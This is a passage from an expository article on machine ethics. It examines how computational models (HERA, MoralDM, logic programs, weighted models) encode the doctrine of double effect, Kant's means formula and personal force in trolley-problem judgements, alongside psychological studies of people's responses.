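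The sum also leaves out information that other rules need. A total of 3 could be three deaths or ten lost legs, so a rule that applies only to killing cannot work from the total. If the total also includes money, saving $11 million outweighs a death in a model that values a life at $10 million. Governments use figures like that to decide how much to spend on small reductions in risk, but that doesn't mean a hospital may let a particular patient die to save the money.

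A designer could instead keep deaths, injuries and costs as separate variables and compare deaths first, using the others only to break ties. To protect Jones from the viewers, the model would also have to rank injuries above annoyances. A strict order is a problem because almost every action carries some risk of death. An ambulance on its way to a man with a broken leg might hit a pedestrian, and if any chance of a death outweighs any number of injuries, the model will never send it. Ignoring risks below one in a million would allow the model to send the ambulance, but would add another sharp threshold.

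## Using people as a means

The switch case and the footbridge case have the same death toll, so no method of counting deaths can distinguish them. They differ in the role of the person who dies. Kant's ethics and the doctrine of double effect give two accounts of why this role might matter, and programmers have tried to encode both.

### Kant's formula and the word "merely"

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that people should treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "never merely as a means" but always also as an end. This rule still allows people to use each other in some ways. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting to the station, and the driver has no complaint, because he agreed to the trip and earns money from it. A passenger who plans to run off without paying uses the driver merely as a means, because the driver can't agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know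 about it.

Many philosophers therefore read the formula as a rule about possible consent. On a version that Samuel Kerstein discusses, a person can consent to a use only if she could prevent it by refusing. Neither the cheated driver nor the man on the bridge, whom nobody asks, has a chance to refuse. On this reading, the formula can apply even where there is no harm. For example, a passenger who got a free ride by inventing an emergency would be using the driver merely as a means, even if the driver enjoyed the trip.

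### The conditions of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is about harm. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, traces it to Thomas Aquinas and credits Foot's 1967 paper with bringing it into mainstream philosophy. It applies to acts that have both a good and a bad effect, and in its usual form it permits them only if:

- the act itself is good or neutral;
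- the agent intends the good effect;
- the agent does not intend the bad effect;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

In the standard example, an air force may bomb a munitions factory if enough is at stake, even though it foresees that some civilians nearby will die, but it may not bomb civilians to break the enemy's will, even if this would shorten the war and save just as many people.

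### Three variables under one name

A flag for "uses someone as a means" could record whether the agent intends the harm, whether the goal depends on the harm, or whether the agent uses someone who has no chance to refuse. In the bombing of civilians, the answer to all three is yes. In other cases the answers differ:

| Case | Does the agent intend the harm? | Does the goal depend on the harm? | Does the agent use someone who cannot refuse? |
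| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An air force bombs civilians to break the enemy's will | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bystander diverts the trolley to save five, and also because he hates the man on the side track | Yes | No | No |
| A surgeon breaks a crooked bone, at the patient's request, to straighten it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ian shoves a man off a bridge, hoping that he will land unhurt beside a switch and divert the trolley | No | No | Yes |

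The surgeon case is a problem for double effect because breaking the bone is a bad effect and the means to a good one, which the fourth condition, read literally, forbids. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, make the same point about a man who has his leg amputated to save his life. Kant's formula allows both operations, since the person the surgeon cuts is also the person the surgeon is trying to help.

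The footbridge case is missing from the table because it is hard to classify. The bystander needs the man's body on the track, but he does not need the man to die and would be glad if he survived. So the bystander could argue that the death is only a side effect. Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the bombing of civilians. The air force needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead, but its plan would still work if they all came back to life after the war.

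Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death seems too close to what the agent intends to count as a side effect. Warren Quinn responded by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim in something that serves the agent's goal, while foreseeing that this will harm the victim, instead of asking whether the agent intends the harm. The bystander on the bridge clearly intends this involvement. Quinn's version brings double effect closer to Kant, because the objection is now to using the man rather than to intending his death.

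T. M. Scanlon doubts that intentions usually decide whether an act is permissible. Saptawijaya and Pereira explain in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* that he thinks people confuse whether there are good enough reasons for an act with whether the agent decided for those reasons. The bystander who hates the man on the side track saves the same five people as any other bystander would, and it would be strange to tell him that he may throw the switch only once he has stopped hating the man. His hatred is a reason to criticise him, but it doesn't make the diversion wrong. Scanlon allows that intention can affect permissibility in some cases, including threats and discrimination. If he is right about the other cases, a model should output separate assessments of the act and the agent, and use the agent's intention mainly for the second.

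### Removing the victim

Cushman tells a means from a side effect by asking whether the plan would still work if the victim were not there. It would in the switch case but not in the footbridge case. A program can apply this test by rerunning the situation without the victim, much as it can test for doing harm by rerunning the situation without the agent.

The test can go wrong when the victim helps in some way other than by being hit. Suppose the switch is locked, and the man on the side track calls out the code before anyone realises that the trolley will hit him. Without him the five would die, but the plan uses his knowledge rather than his death. A finer test would leave the man where he is and remove only the collision. If the trolley could pass through him, the five would still live, so his death is a side effect. In the bridge case, a trolley that passed through the man would go on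 to kill the five, so his death is a means of saving them.

Going further and removing only the death would be a mistake. If the man on the bridge survived the collision, the trolley would still stop, so the test would class his death as a side effect. A programmer who has to choose between removing the person, the collision and the death therefore faces the problem of closeness again.

The test also has a graded version. If a plan has some chance of working with the victim present, and a lower or equal chance without him, the plan's dependence on him is

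(chance with him − chance without him) / chance with him.

This measure is 0 in the switch case and 1 in the footbridge case. If a concrete block behind the man would stop the trolley 90% of the time, and his body raises the chance to 95%, the measure is about 0.05. A designer who wanted a linguistic variable could define "largely a means" as a fuzzy set on this scale. However, the scale measures how much the plan depends on the man, not whether the agent intends to harm him.

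### The loop case and triple effect

Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a harder case, in which the side track curves round and rejoins the main track. A diverted trolley would come back and kill the five from the other side, except that a heavy man is standing on the loop and his body will stop it.

The plan would fail if he were not there, so he counts as a means under the test, like the man on the bridge. Yet the bystander acts exactly as in the switch case. Thomson found it hard to believe that an extra stretch of track that the trolley will never run over could make so much moral difference. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka as reporting that most moral philosophers consider the diversion permissible.

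Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain why a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people even though it would loop back towards them if it didn't hit a man on the other track. The doctrine distinguishes between acting in order to bring something about and acting because it will come about. In one of her examples, a woman wants to give a party for fun but doesn't want to be left with the mess. She goes ahead because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help her clean up, but she doesn't give the party in order to make them feel indebted. Likewise, Kamm argues, the bystander throws the switch to get the trolley away from the five. This creates a new problem, since the trolley could come back, and he goes ahead because the man's body will stop it, but not in order to hit the man.

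Pereira and Saptawijaya compare the original loop case with one in which the loop is empty until the bystander shoves a man onto it. The shove has no purpose except to put him in the trolley's path, so the doctrine of triple effect forbids it. This suggests that a program could check for any step in the plan that serves only to bring about the harm. The original case has no such step, because throwing the switch also removes the first threat to the five.

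Kamm's reply is ingenious, but the bystander would leave the switch alone if the man were not on the loop, and the rescue succeeds only by crushing him. Her distinction is useful to people who already think the diversion is permissible, but it gives those who think it wrong little reason to change their minds.

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, describes the case in which Ian shoves a man towards a switch. They hold that triple effect permits this because Ian hopes the man will survive, but that double effect forbids it. However, double effect usually forbids harming someone as a means, and Ian's plan works only if the man is well enough to throw the switch. Their verdict makes sense if double effect forbids using the man at all, as Quinn's version comes close to doing. A programmer has to know which version is meant before writing the rule.

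### Logic programs for the trolley cases

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote some of the early programs that apply double effect. One of their programs generates the possible decisions and works out what would follow from each. It then discards any decision that breaks a fixed constraint, such as the ban on intentional killing, and ranks the rest by their consequences.

The program models six trolley cases. In one, Victor can throw a switch that drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. In another, Walter can throw a switch that collapses the footbridge onto the track while a man happens to be standing on it. The program is meant to forbid Victor's action, because the man would stop the trolley, and permit Walter's, because the bridge would stop it.

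The constraint is only as reliable as the labels it is applied to. In the code that Han and colleagues print for the switch case, the programmer has labelled the killing "ni_kill", which evidently stands for non-intentional killing, so the program never has to work out whether the killing is intentional. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, describes a program that fixes the background facts from what it has observed, changes one event, and checks whether the goal would still come about. For this program, the programmer supplies the causal rules rather than the label.

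Numbers entered by hand can mislead too. Han and colleagues revise the switch case so that the five may help one another off the track. Each has a 0.6 probability of getting help. Those who get help die with a probability of 0.4, and those who don't are certain to die. The chance that all five die is about 0.11. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54 deaths, which is fewer than the one death on the side track, so it recommends doing nothing. But this calculation leaves out every outcome in which between one and four people die. Each of the five has a 0.64 probability of dying, so the expected toll is 3.2, and a program that minimised expected deaths would throw the switch.

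### The footbridge in HERA

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library that can evaluate the same situation under several ethical principles in turn. HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") represents situations as causal agency models, which are causal models in which the programmer also lists the available actions, the agent's intentions, and a utility for each action and consequence. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

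For the switch case, Lindner and colleagues assign a utility of −1 to the one person's death and 5 to the survival of the five, so throwing the switch has a total utility of 4. The bystander intends only to prevent the five deaths, and the one person's death does not cause the five to survive. HERA's version of double effect therefore permits throwing the switch.

Their worked examples do not include the footbridge case, but it takes only three equations:

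- *hit* = *push* (the trolley hits the man if the bystander pushes him);
- *dies* = *hit* (the man dies if the trolley hits him);
- *saved* = *hit* (the five survive if the trolley hits him).

HERA's verdict on the push depends on whether the programmer counts being hit by a trolley as bad in itself. Suppose the utilities are −1 for *dies*, 5 for *saved* and 0 for the rest. HERA tests whether the death is a means by setting *dies* to false and leaving the other equations alone. *Saved* is still true, so the death is not a means, and double effect permits the push. If the programmer also gives *hit* a utility of −1, a bad event does cause the good one, and HERA forbids the push.

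One of the published examples has a related problem. A boat is sinking, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits this under double effect. Lindner and colleagues explain that the act does not cause his death, because he would have drowned anyway. Many people would accept the verdict, but the same reasoning implies that Sassan the assassin does not cause Victor's death if Baxter is standing by to shoot Victor anyway.

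The ban on bad means is also absolute. In another example, a care robot falsely tells Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. HERA forbids the lie because his false belief (−1) is the means to his health (5). It would still forbid the lie if his health were worth 5,000.

### Kant's formula in HERA

Lindner and Bentzen added Kant's formula to the same library. Their models also list the people involved and record which events affect each of them, with a plus or a minus sign. A person is treated as an end if some goal of the act affects her positively and none affects her negatively. For being treated as a means, they offer two readings:

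- Reading 1: something the act brings about affects her and also causes the goal.
- Reading 2: any direct consequence of the act affects her.

An act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. In the switch case, Reading 1 permits the diversion because what happens to the man on the side track does not help to save the five. Reading 2 forbids it because the diversion affects him and no goal benefits him. Reading 2 also forbids the push, but Reading 1 forbids it only if the programmer records that the collision itself affects the man, not only that his death does.

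The definition is stricter than one might expect. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone gains, yet the formula forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is a means and not one of Bob's goals. For the same reason, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among his goals. On the consent reading of Kant, the passenger needs no such goal because the driver agreed to the trip, but Lindner and Bentzen's model has no variable for consent.

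Bob can make his act permissible by adding Alice's happiness to his goals, even if this changes nothing he does. A program that writes its own goals could make its acts permissible in the same way. The formula alone also permits Bob to watch Alice drown, because he is not using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second rule, which is to choose the permissible act whose goals benefit the most people.

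*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that the method rests on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The objection is fair because a person has to enter every plus and minus sign, though the utilities in HERA's version of double effect are no more objective.

### Double effect in a logic of beliefs and intentions

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) extend the event calculus with operators for what the agent knows, believes and intends, because they think a program needs to represent these. They also add to the doctrine the condition that an agent whose act has bad effects must wish that the situation were different and the act unnecessary. They leave this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

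Their definition of a means is a formal version of removing the victim. The program takes the bad effect, deletes every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in it, and checks whether the good effect still follows. In their versions of the switch and footbridge cases, the trolley threatens two people instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5. Switching meets all the formal conditions. Pushing fails only the deletion test, because once the program deletes the formulas that mention the man, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die.

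They call the definition "far from perfect". If someone breaks a window with a bat, the program deletes the window along with the bat, so the window can't break. The definition would also class the man on the loop as a means, and would make the same mistake as the simpler test does about the man who calls out the code.

The programmer supplies nearly 40 formulas for each scenario, along with the utilities and the threshold. The programmer also supplies an obligation to save the two people. From this obligation and the agent's belief that it has the obligation, the program infers that the agent intends to save them. That inference is reasonable for an agent that always intends to do its duty.

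Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a system's intentions cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone. They imagine two driverless cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it whenever possible. Only the other car complies with double effect. Checking a system therefore requires access to its intentions, and asking it is not enough because it may not answer honestly.

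### Inferring the intention

Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, tried to infer an agent's intention from the agent's choice. They used influence diagrams, which are causal models with added nodes for the agent's decision and for how much the agent values each outcome. They assumed that people choose what they value most, and inferred those values from the choice. For example, someone who diverts a trolley away from his brother and towards several strangers probably cares more about his brother than about them.

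The model then compares the chosen act with the alternative to find which outcomes explain the choice. It counts those outcomes and the steps that lead to them as intended, and other foreseen outcomes as side effects. In the model, permissibility depends on how much good the act does and whether the agent intends harm. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the model predicted people's ratings of intention and permissibility well in familiar and new trolley cases.

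The programmer no longer enters the intention but still draws the diagram, which is where the problem of closeness now arises. In the model, the bystander on the bridge intends the death if the collision and the death share a node, but he may intend only the collision if they have separate nodes.

An observer may also be unsure what the agent did. Han and colleagues model a jury that knows only that Ian was on the bridge and that a man fell from it. If Ian was running and the bridge was slippery, the probability that he shoved the man on purpose is 0.05, and the program's verdict is not guilty. If he was not running and the bridge was not slippery, the probability is 0.97, and the verdict is guilty. Both figures are probabilities rather than fuzzy degrees of intention.

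### How much people care about means

In programs that apply double effect as a fixed rule, an act is impermissible if it uses a harm as a means. The evidence on people's judgements is less clear-cut. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), about 5,000 visitors to a website judged trolley cases. Of the visitors, 89% said that diverting the trolley was permissible and 11% said that pushing the man was. A much larger share, 51%, said the bystander should push in the study by Awad and colleagues, which used a different sample and question.

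The two cases also differ in physical contact, so Hauser and colleagues added a second pair in which both agents throw a switch. Ned diverts the train onto a loop, where a heavy man will slow it down. Oscar does the same, but on his loop a heavy object with a man standing in front of it will slow the train. Ned uses the man as a means, whereas the harm to the man on Oscar's loop is a side effect. In this pair, 56% of participants judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible. So the gap shrinks from 78 points to 16 when contact is the same in both cases, and most participants still allow Ned to use the man as a means.

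Based on a study by John Mikhail, Pereira and Saptawijaya aimed to have their program forbid the loop diversion. According to May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, 48% of Mikhail's participants permitted it, compared with 62% for the version with the heavy object. A small change in the sample is enough to reverse the majority, so "impermissible" is a poor summary of what people think.

Some later studies did not find even this gap. May reports that Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) used scenarios modelled closely on Mikhail's and found no significant difference between the two loops. Waldmann and Dieterich suggested that Mikhail's wording explained the gap, since he had called the man a "heavy object" in only one version. In other kinds of story, using someone as a means does affect people's judgements. In one pair that Cushman describes, the pilot of a boat is racing to save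 five drowning swimmers. In the first version, the sudden acceleration will make his passenger fall off and drown. In the second, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, and the pilot accelerates to throw him off. People judge the second slightly worse. When researchers isolate the distinction in this way, they find a difference of about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

People are also poor at explaining these judgements. Hauser and colleagues asked participants who had permitted the diversion but not the push to justify the difference. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any real difference between the cases, even an irrelevant one. Only 30% of the 330 usable answers were sufficient, or 41% among people who had read moral philosophy. For the two loop cases, they had to contact participants again after about 20 weeks, because hardly anyone judged such similar stories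 differently in one sitting. Three of the 23 usable justifications were sufficient. Another 45 were unusable, mostly because at least one coder thought the participant had added assumptions, so some of these people may have been judging a different situation from the one described. A modeller therefore can't find out which variables matter simply by asking people for their reasons.

### Personal force

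Greene and colleagues (2009) found that much of the reaction to the footbridge case depends on personal force, which an agent uses when the force of his own muscles acts directly on the victim. In three versions that all used the man as a means, 31% of participants approved of pushing him by hand, 33% of pushing him with a pole, and 63% of using a distant switch to drop him through a trapdoor.

Personal force alone also seems to matter little. In another version, the agent has to run across a narrow bridge to reach a switch, and will knock a man off on the way. This takes personal force, but the man's fall is a side effect, and 81% approved. A descriptive model should therefore include a term for the combination of using someone as a means and using personal force, because adding separate penalties for each would not reproduce this pattern.

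Later work broadly supports this. In a meta-analysis of 101 results from about 24,000 participants, Adam Feltz and Joshua May (2017) found that people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, but that the size of the difference depends mainly on whether the agent has personal contact with the victim. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments with over 27,000 people in 45 countries. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. The interaction between personal force and intention was clear in the Western group, but the evidence was inconclusive elsewhere.

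### Is the distinction a by-product?

Cushman argues that people's sensitivity to means is probably an accident of how minds work. It may come from the way people attribute intentions. In his study with Young, participants rated even harmless outcomes as more intentional when they were means. People normally have good reason to condemn intended harm more than accidental harm, and harm used as a means resembles typical intended harm.

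The other possible source is how people plan. Someone who wants a sandwich sets a sub-goal of getting bread, and then a further sub-goal of opening the cupboard. Considering every possible sub-goal would take far too long, so the brain may rely on a quick mechanism that favours those that have worked out well before. Harming a person has usually worked out badly, so the mechanism steers people away from any plan that includes it as a sub-goal. A side effect is not a sub-goal, so the mechanism does not respond to it, and only slower reasoning about consequences takes it into account.

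If this is right, the distinction should also appear where morality is not involved. Cushman mentions preliminary, unpublished results in which the distinction affected whether people would smear themselves with animal faeces to keep a hungry wolf away. He does not claim to know which explanation is correct, but he thinks both make the distinction look like "a psychological mistake".

Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied 300 philosophers and 900 other academics and found that the order of the cases affected both groups' judgements. It also affected whether the philosophers went on to endorse double effect as a general principle, and this effect was stronger for them than for the other academics.

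Cushman accepts that a psychological accident could match a moral truth. People's ability to do algebra is presumably also a by-product, and nobody takes that as evidence against algebra.

His claim that the distinction has no useful function is also open to doubt. He argues that someone who knowingly causes harm is equally dangerous whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and gives the example of a man who locks a meat freezer for the weekend, knowing that his uncle is inside. That man is dangerous. But a bystander who is willing to divert a trolley would be glad to find the side track empty, whereas one who is willing to push someone in front of it would have to find someone to push. People who will use others as a means have a reason to seek out victims, so it makes sense to be more wary of them.

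Quinn's defenders can add that his view is about what people may demand of one another. The man on the bridge can object that his body is not there for others to use, and this objection does not depend on how anyone's brain selects sub-goals. But Quinn and Kamm also rely heavily on reactions to particular cases, and Cushman's challenge is harder to answer there. A philosopher who cites the footbridge case in support of double effect has to show that readers are reacting to the use of the man and not to the shove.

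## How the variables are combined into a judgement

Suppose a program has worked out all four values for the footbridge case. It still has no verdict, because the five lives count in favour of pushing, while doing harm and using the man as a means count against it. Some models settle such conflicts with rules, so that a single value can decide the case. Others give each variable a weight and add up the results, so that enough lives can outweigh anything else. (A fuzzy rule base falls somewhere in between, since its rules apply to a degree.)

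### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, compared moral judgement with language. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks they judge acts in a similar way, by applying unconscious rules that are partly innate. Whether the rules are innate is disputed, but his model of the steps doesn't depend on it. As Munneke and Szymanik (2015) explain in *A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory*, the model builds a judgement in five stages. In the footbridge case they go roughly like this:

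1. The temporal structure puts the events in order. The bystander pushes the man, he falls, and the trolley hits him and stops.
2. The causal structure records who does what to whom, and with what result. The push causes the collision, which kills the man and saves the five.
3. The moral structure marks each effect as good, bad or neutral.
4. The intentional structure separates what the agent intends from what the agent merely foresees. The collision is how the plan works, so it is intended.
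5. The deontic structure applies rules about what is permitted or forbidden.

For the trolley cases, the last stage needs only two rules: a ban on intentional battery (harmful contact without consent) and the doctrine of double effect. The model classifies throwing the switch as permissible because the act itself is neutral and the death on the side track is a side effect. It classifies pushing the man as forbidden because the push itself is battery and the bystander does it as a means.

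The number of people matters only at the end, when double effect requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the bad one. An error at an earlier stage carries through to the verdict. For example, if the causal structure omitted that the man's body stops the trolley, the collision would no longer count as a means.

### Rules that excuses can defeat

Mikhail's rules have the form "an act is forbidden if and only if it has these features", and they use classical logic, in which new information never removes a conclusion. But new information can change people's moral conclusions. Most people condemn a burglar who steals from a pharmacy, but many change their minds when they learn that he took a medicine to save his wife's life and couldn't get it any other way.

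Munneke and Szymanik therefore replace Mikhail's rules with default rules, which hold unless there is evidence of an exception. The textbook example is that a bird can fly unless it turns out to be a penguin. Their moral versions are:

- an act is impermissible if and only if it is bad and there is no alleviation;
- an act is permissible if and only if it is good and there is no aggravation.

An alleviation is an excuse such as self-defence, and an aggravation is something like a bad motive. The program treats both as absent until it has information to the contrary. This is useful because most descriptions of an assault don't mention whether the attacker was defending himself.

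But the two rules leave some acts neither permissible nor impermissible. The burglar's theft is bad but excused, so it is not impermissible under the first rule. It is not permissible under the second rule either, because only good acts are. The rules also make every excuse all-or-nothing, although provocation might excuse a slap without excusing a stabbing.

Munneke and Szymanik tested their theory on the Knobe effect. In the philosopher Joshua Knobe's story, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care that it will harm the environment. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect is good, they don't say that he intended it. Munneke and Szymanik suggest that a lack of intention would excuse the chairman, and that people who condemn him deny him this excuse by insisting that he meant to do harm.

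Researchers recruited 241 participants and excluded 12 who failed control questions. Each participant read one of eight versions of a story in which a programme either destroyed one tree or severely hurt the environment. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the severe harm as more intentional (80) than the destruction of one tree (73). Ratings of intention and immorality were weakly correlated (0.28).

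These results are consistent with the theory but give it little support. Participants may have condemned the agent because they thought he meant the harm, which reverses the proposed explanation. Versions of the story also differed in whether he was a chief executive or a loving father, and in whether he cared about the damage. Both details seem like plausible aggravations or excuses, but neither had a detectable effect. Munneke and Szymanik conclude that people don't accept them as valid excuses here. They may be right, but unless the theory specifies in advance what counts as an excuse, it can accommodate almost any result.

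### Protected values in MoralDM

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program that combines rules with a rough comparison of numbers. It draws on research about protected or "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade off against other things. In one story from that research, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy.

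The program has three ways of deciding:

- If no protected value is at stake, it picks the option with the highest total utility.
- If one is at stake and the utilities are of a similar size, it picks the option that doesn't violate the value.
- If one is at stake but the utilities are of different orders of magnitude, it again picks the highest.

This amounts to a form of threshold deontology in which the threshold can move. Two utilities count as close if they differ by at most *k* times the larger of their absolute values. For example, 100 and 80 are close if *k* is 0.2 or more. When a protected value is involved, the program raises *k* and so becomes less sensitive to numbers.

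For the convoy, diverting has a utility of 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 dead) and doing nothing has a utility of −900. According to Dehghani and colleagues, the program raises *k* from 0 to its maximum of 1, classes the two utilities as close, and leaves the convoy alone. Participants gave the same answer. But the utilities differ by 1,800, and *k* times the larger one is only 900, so the published formula does not class them as close and does not produce that answer.

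*Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, a companion paper by the same team, says that MoralDM becomes less sensitive to numbers when an act causes harm indirectly, whereas the other paper says it becomes more sensitive. Anyone rebuilding the program would have to guess which is right.

MoralDM also reasons by analogy. It compares a new case with those it has already solved, and copies the decision from the ones with the most similar structure. The convoy case, for instance, resembles a case about moving money from a road-safety programme that saves 50 lives a year to another that would save 200. If the analogy and the rules lead to different decisions, MoralDM follows the rules.

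The program matched participants' choices in all eight scenarios of one test and in 11 of 12 in another. In the 12-scenario test, the rules alone matched eight choices and analogy alone matched 11. A program that always chose the option with the lower utility would also have got a perfect score on the eight-scenario test, because participants chose that option every time.

### Weights, and a worked example

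In a weighted model, no single variable determines the judgement. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents one for the Moral Machine survey of driverless-car dilemmas. For each option, the model counts features of the people it would save, such as how many are old, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results. A sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, converts the difference between the two options' totals into a probability, which is 0.5 when the totals are equal.

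Every respondent has their own weights, but a typical session contains only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. The model therefore assumes that the weights of people in a group cluster around an average, so one Dane's answers help to predict another's. Kim and colleagues trained it on the first eight answers from each respondent and predicted the other five. Accuracy improved as they added respondents, up to 128, but not in a version that treated each person in isolation.

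The same method works for the variables in the trolley cases. With weights invented for illustration, let

permissibility = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)),

*s* = ln(saved / killed) − 0.5 × doing − 2 × means.

Here "doing" and "means" are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and ln is the natural logarithm. The remaining variable, whether the harm is a moral matter, determines whether the formula applies. In the switch case, *s* is 1.61 − 0.5 = 1.11, which gives a permissibility of about 0.75. In the footbridge case, *s* is 1.61 − 2.5 = −0.89, which gives about 0.29. If the threshold for permissibility is 0.5, the model classifies the diversion as permissible and the push as impermissible.

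The weights are easier to interpret as odds. The odds in favour of the act equal the number of people saved divided by the number killed. Doing the harm divides these odds by about 1.65, and using someone as a means divides them by another 7.4, for a combined factor of about 12.2. In the footbridge case, the act therefore becomes permissible when it saves more than about 12 people, and its permissibility is about 0.99 when it saves 1,000. The formula also gives a sensible answer to Kamm's question about five people on each track. The permissibility of diverting the trolley is 0.38, so the bystander should not divert it.

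A model with an absolute prohibition on using people as means never turns. It agrees with the weighted model about pushing one man to save five, so the standard footbridge case cannot tell them apart. Larger numbers can:

| People saved by pushing one man | Everyone uses the weights | Everyone follows the prohibition | One in five follows the prohibition, the rest use the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
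| 5 | 29% approve | 0% | 23% |
| 12 | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 50 | 80% | 0% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Up to 50 people, the last column looks like a weighted model with slightly different weights. Only the levelling-off at 80% shows that some people never change their judgement, however large the number. A study therefore needs to include very large numbers as well as moderate ones. To find out who follows which rule, it also needs each person to judge several versions.

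Some participants may refuse to push someone to save a million lives because they doubt that the push would work, so researchers would have to ask participants what they thought would happen.

### Adding causal steps and emotions

Wilson and Scheutz, in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, give a value to everything that happens along the way as well as to the outcome. A trolley hitting someone is bad, for example, and the person's death is worse. If an event or fact is a means to the goal, the model multiplies its value by a number greater than 1. The sum of these values is the act's "moral expectation", and the option with the higher sum is more permissible. (Despite the name, the formula contains no probabilities.)

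The scores best matched people's judgements of six of Mikhail's cases when the model included both the multiplier and different values for different events. But Wilson and Scheutz ranked the events by intuition and marked the means by hand, and they report that changing the ranking can have a large effect. A good fit is also easy to find when there are 14 items to rank and only six cases to match.

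They then added a weight for empathy, because people judge the switch case differently depending on who is on the side track. The weight grows with genetic relatedness, which is 0 for a stranger and 0.5 for a son. If the designer sets the strength of this effect to 2, a son's death counts 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 times as much as a stranger's. A descriptive model needs something like this weight, but there seems to be little reason to include it in a prescriptive model for a rescue robot, which has no relatives.

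*Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, is a program designed partly for medical decisions. It scores an action by how well it serves four goals: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being fair. It multiplies the action's contribution to each goal by that goal's importance and adds up the results, as other weighted models do.

It calculates autonomy differently, by multiplying two parts. One is the ability to make a considered choice, which is itself a product:

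information × cognitive functioning × reflection.

A patient who knows nothing about an operation cannot make an autonomous decision about it, however clearly she thinks, so the product is 0. The other part is freedom from interference, a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity. A sum suits this part because someone on a crowded ward has little privacy but may still control what happens to her.

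A drawback of multiplying graded inputs is that the result depends on how many conditions the model uses. Three conditions at 0.8 give 0.51, while six give 0.26. A designer who splits each condition into two could therefore lower a patient's autonomy score without any change in the patient.

The full program also includes the agent's self-interest, emotions and personality. Pontier and colleagues fitted it to half the responses of 153 participants in a criminal-justice experiment, and it then matched the other half better than its separate components did. Extra parameters alone would not explain this improvement, because the second half was not used for fitting. However, the program predicted decisions about crime, which can differ from moral judgements because people sometimes steal while believing that stealing is wrong.

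### Whether the effects simply add up

Most weighted models assume that each variable has the same effect whatever the values of the others. If using someone as a means lowers the score by 2, it does so whether that person is a saint or a thief. Two variables interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about 15 million Moral Machine decisions to look for patterns that a simple sum misses. Their additive model gave each type of character a value, with penalties for making the car swerve and for pedestrians crossing illegally. They compared this 22-parameter model with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters and received the same information. The additive model predicted better from small amounts of data, but the network overtook it as the data grew, so people's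 choices must contain patterns that the sum leaves out.

Researchers can use the network to work out where to look for these patterns, although it does not explain them. Agrawal and colleagues examined the dilemmas in which the two models disagreed, and closed much of the gap by adding features such as whether the two groups differed in age or sex. They avoided relying on the raw data because individual results can be highly unusual. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, the opposite of what both models predicted.

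Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, tested interactions directly by varying whether the agent, the deed and the consequences were good or bad. In one story, a man who may have syphilis has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife. He either tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies to her, and either the suspicion is a false alarm or they are both infected. In the other story, a martial arts instructor on a hijacked plane wants either to protect people or to keep some stolen jewels. He either calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone on board apart from the hijacker either lives or dies.

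In the second of two experiments, 786 participants read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the man's behaviour was from 1 to 10. These are the average effects of changing each component from bad to good:

| Component | Syphilis story | Hijacking story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | +2.05 | +0.50 |
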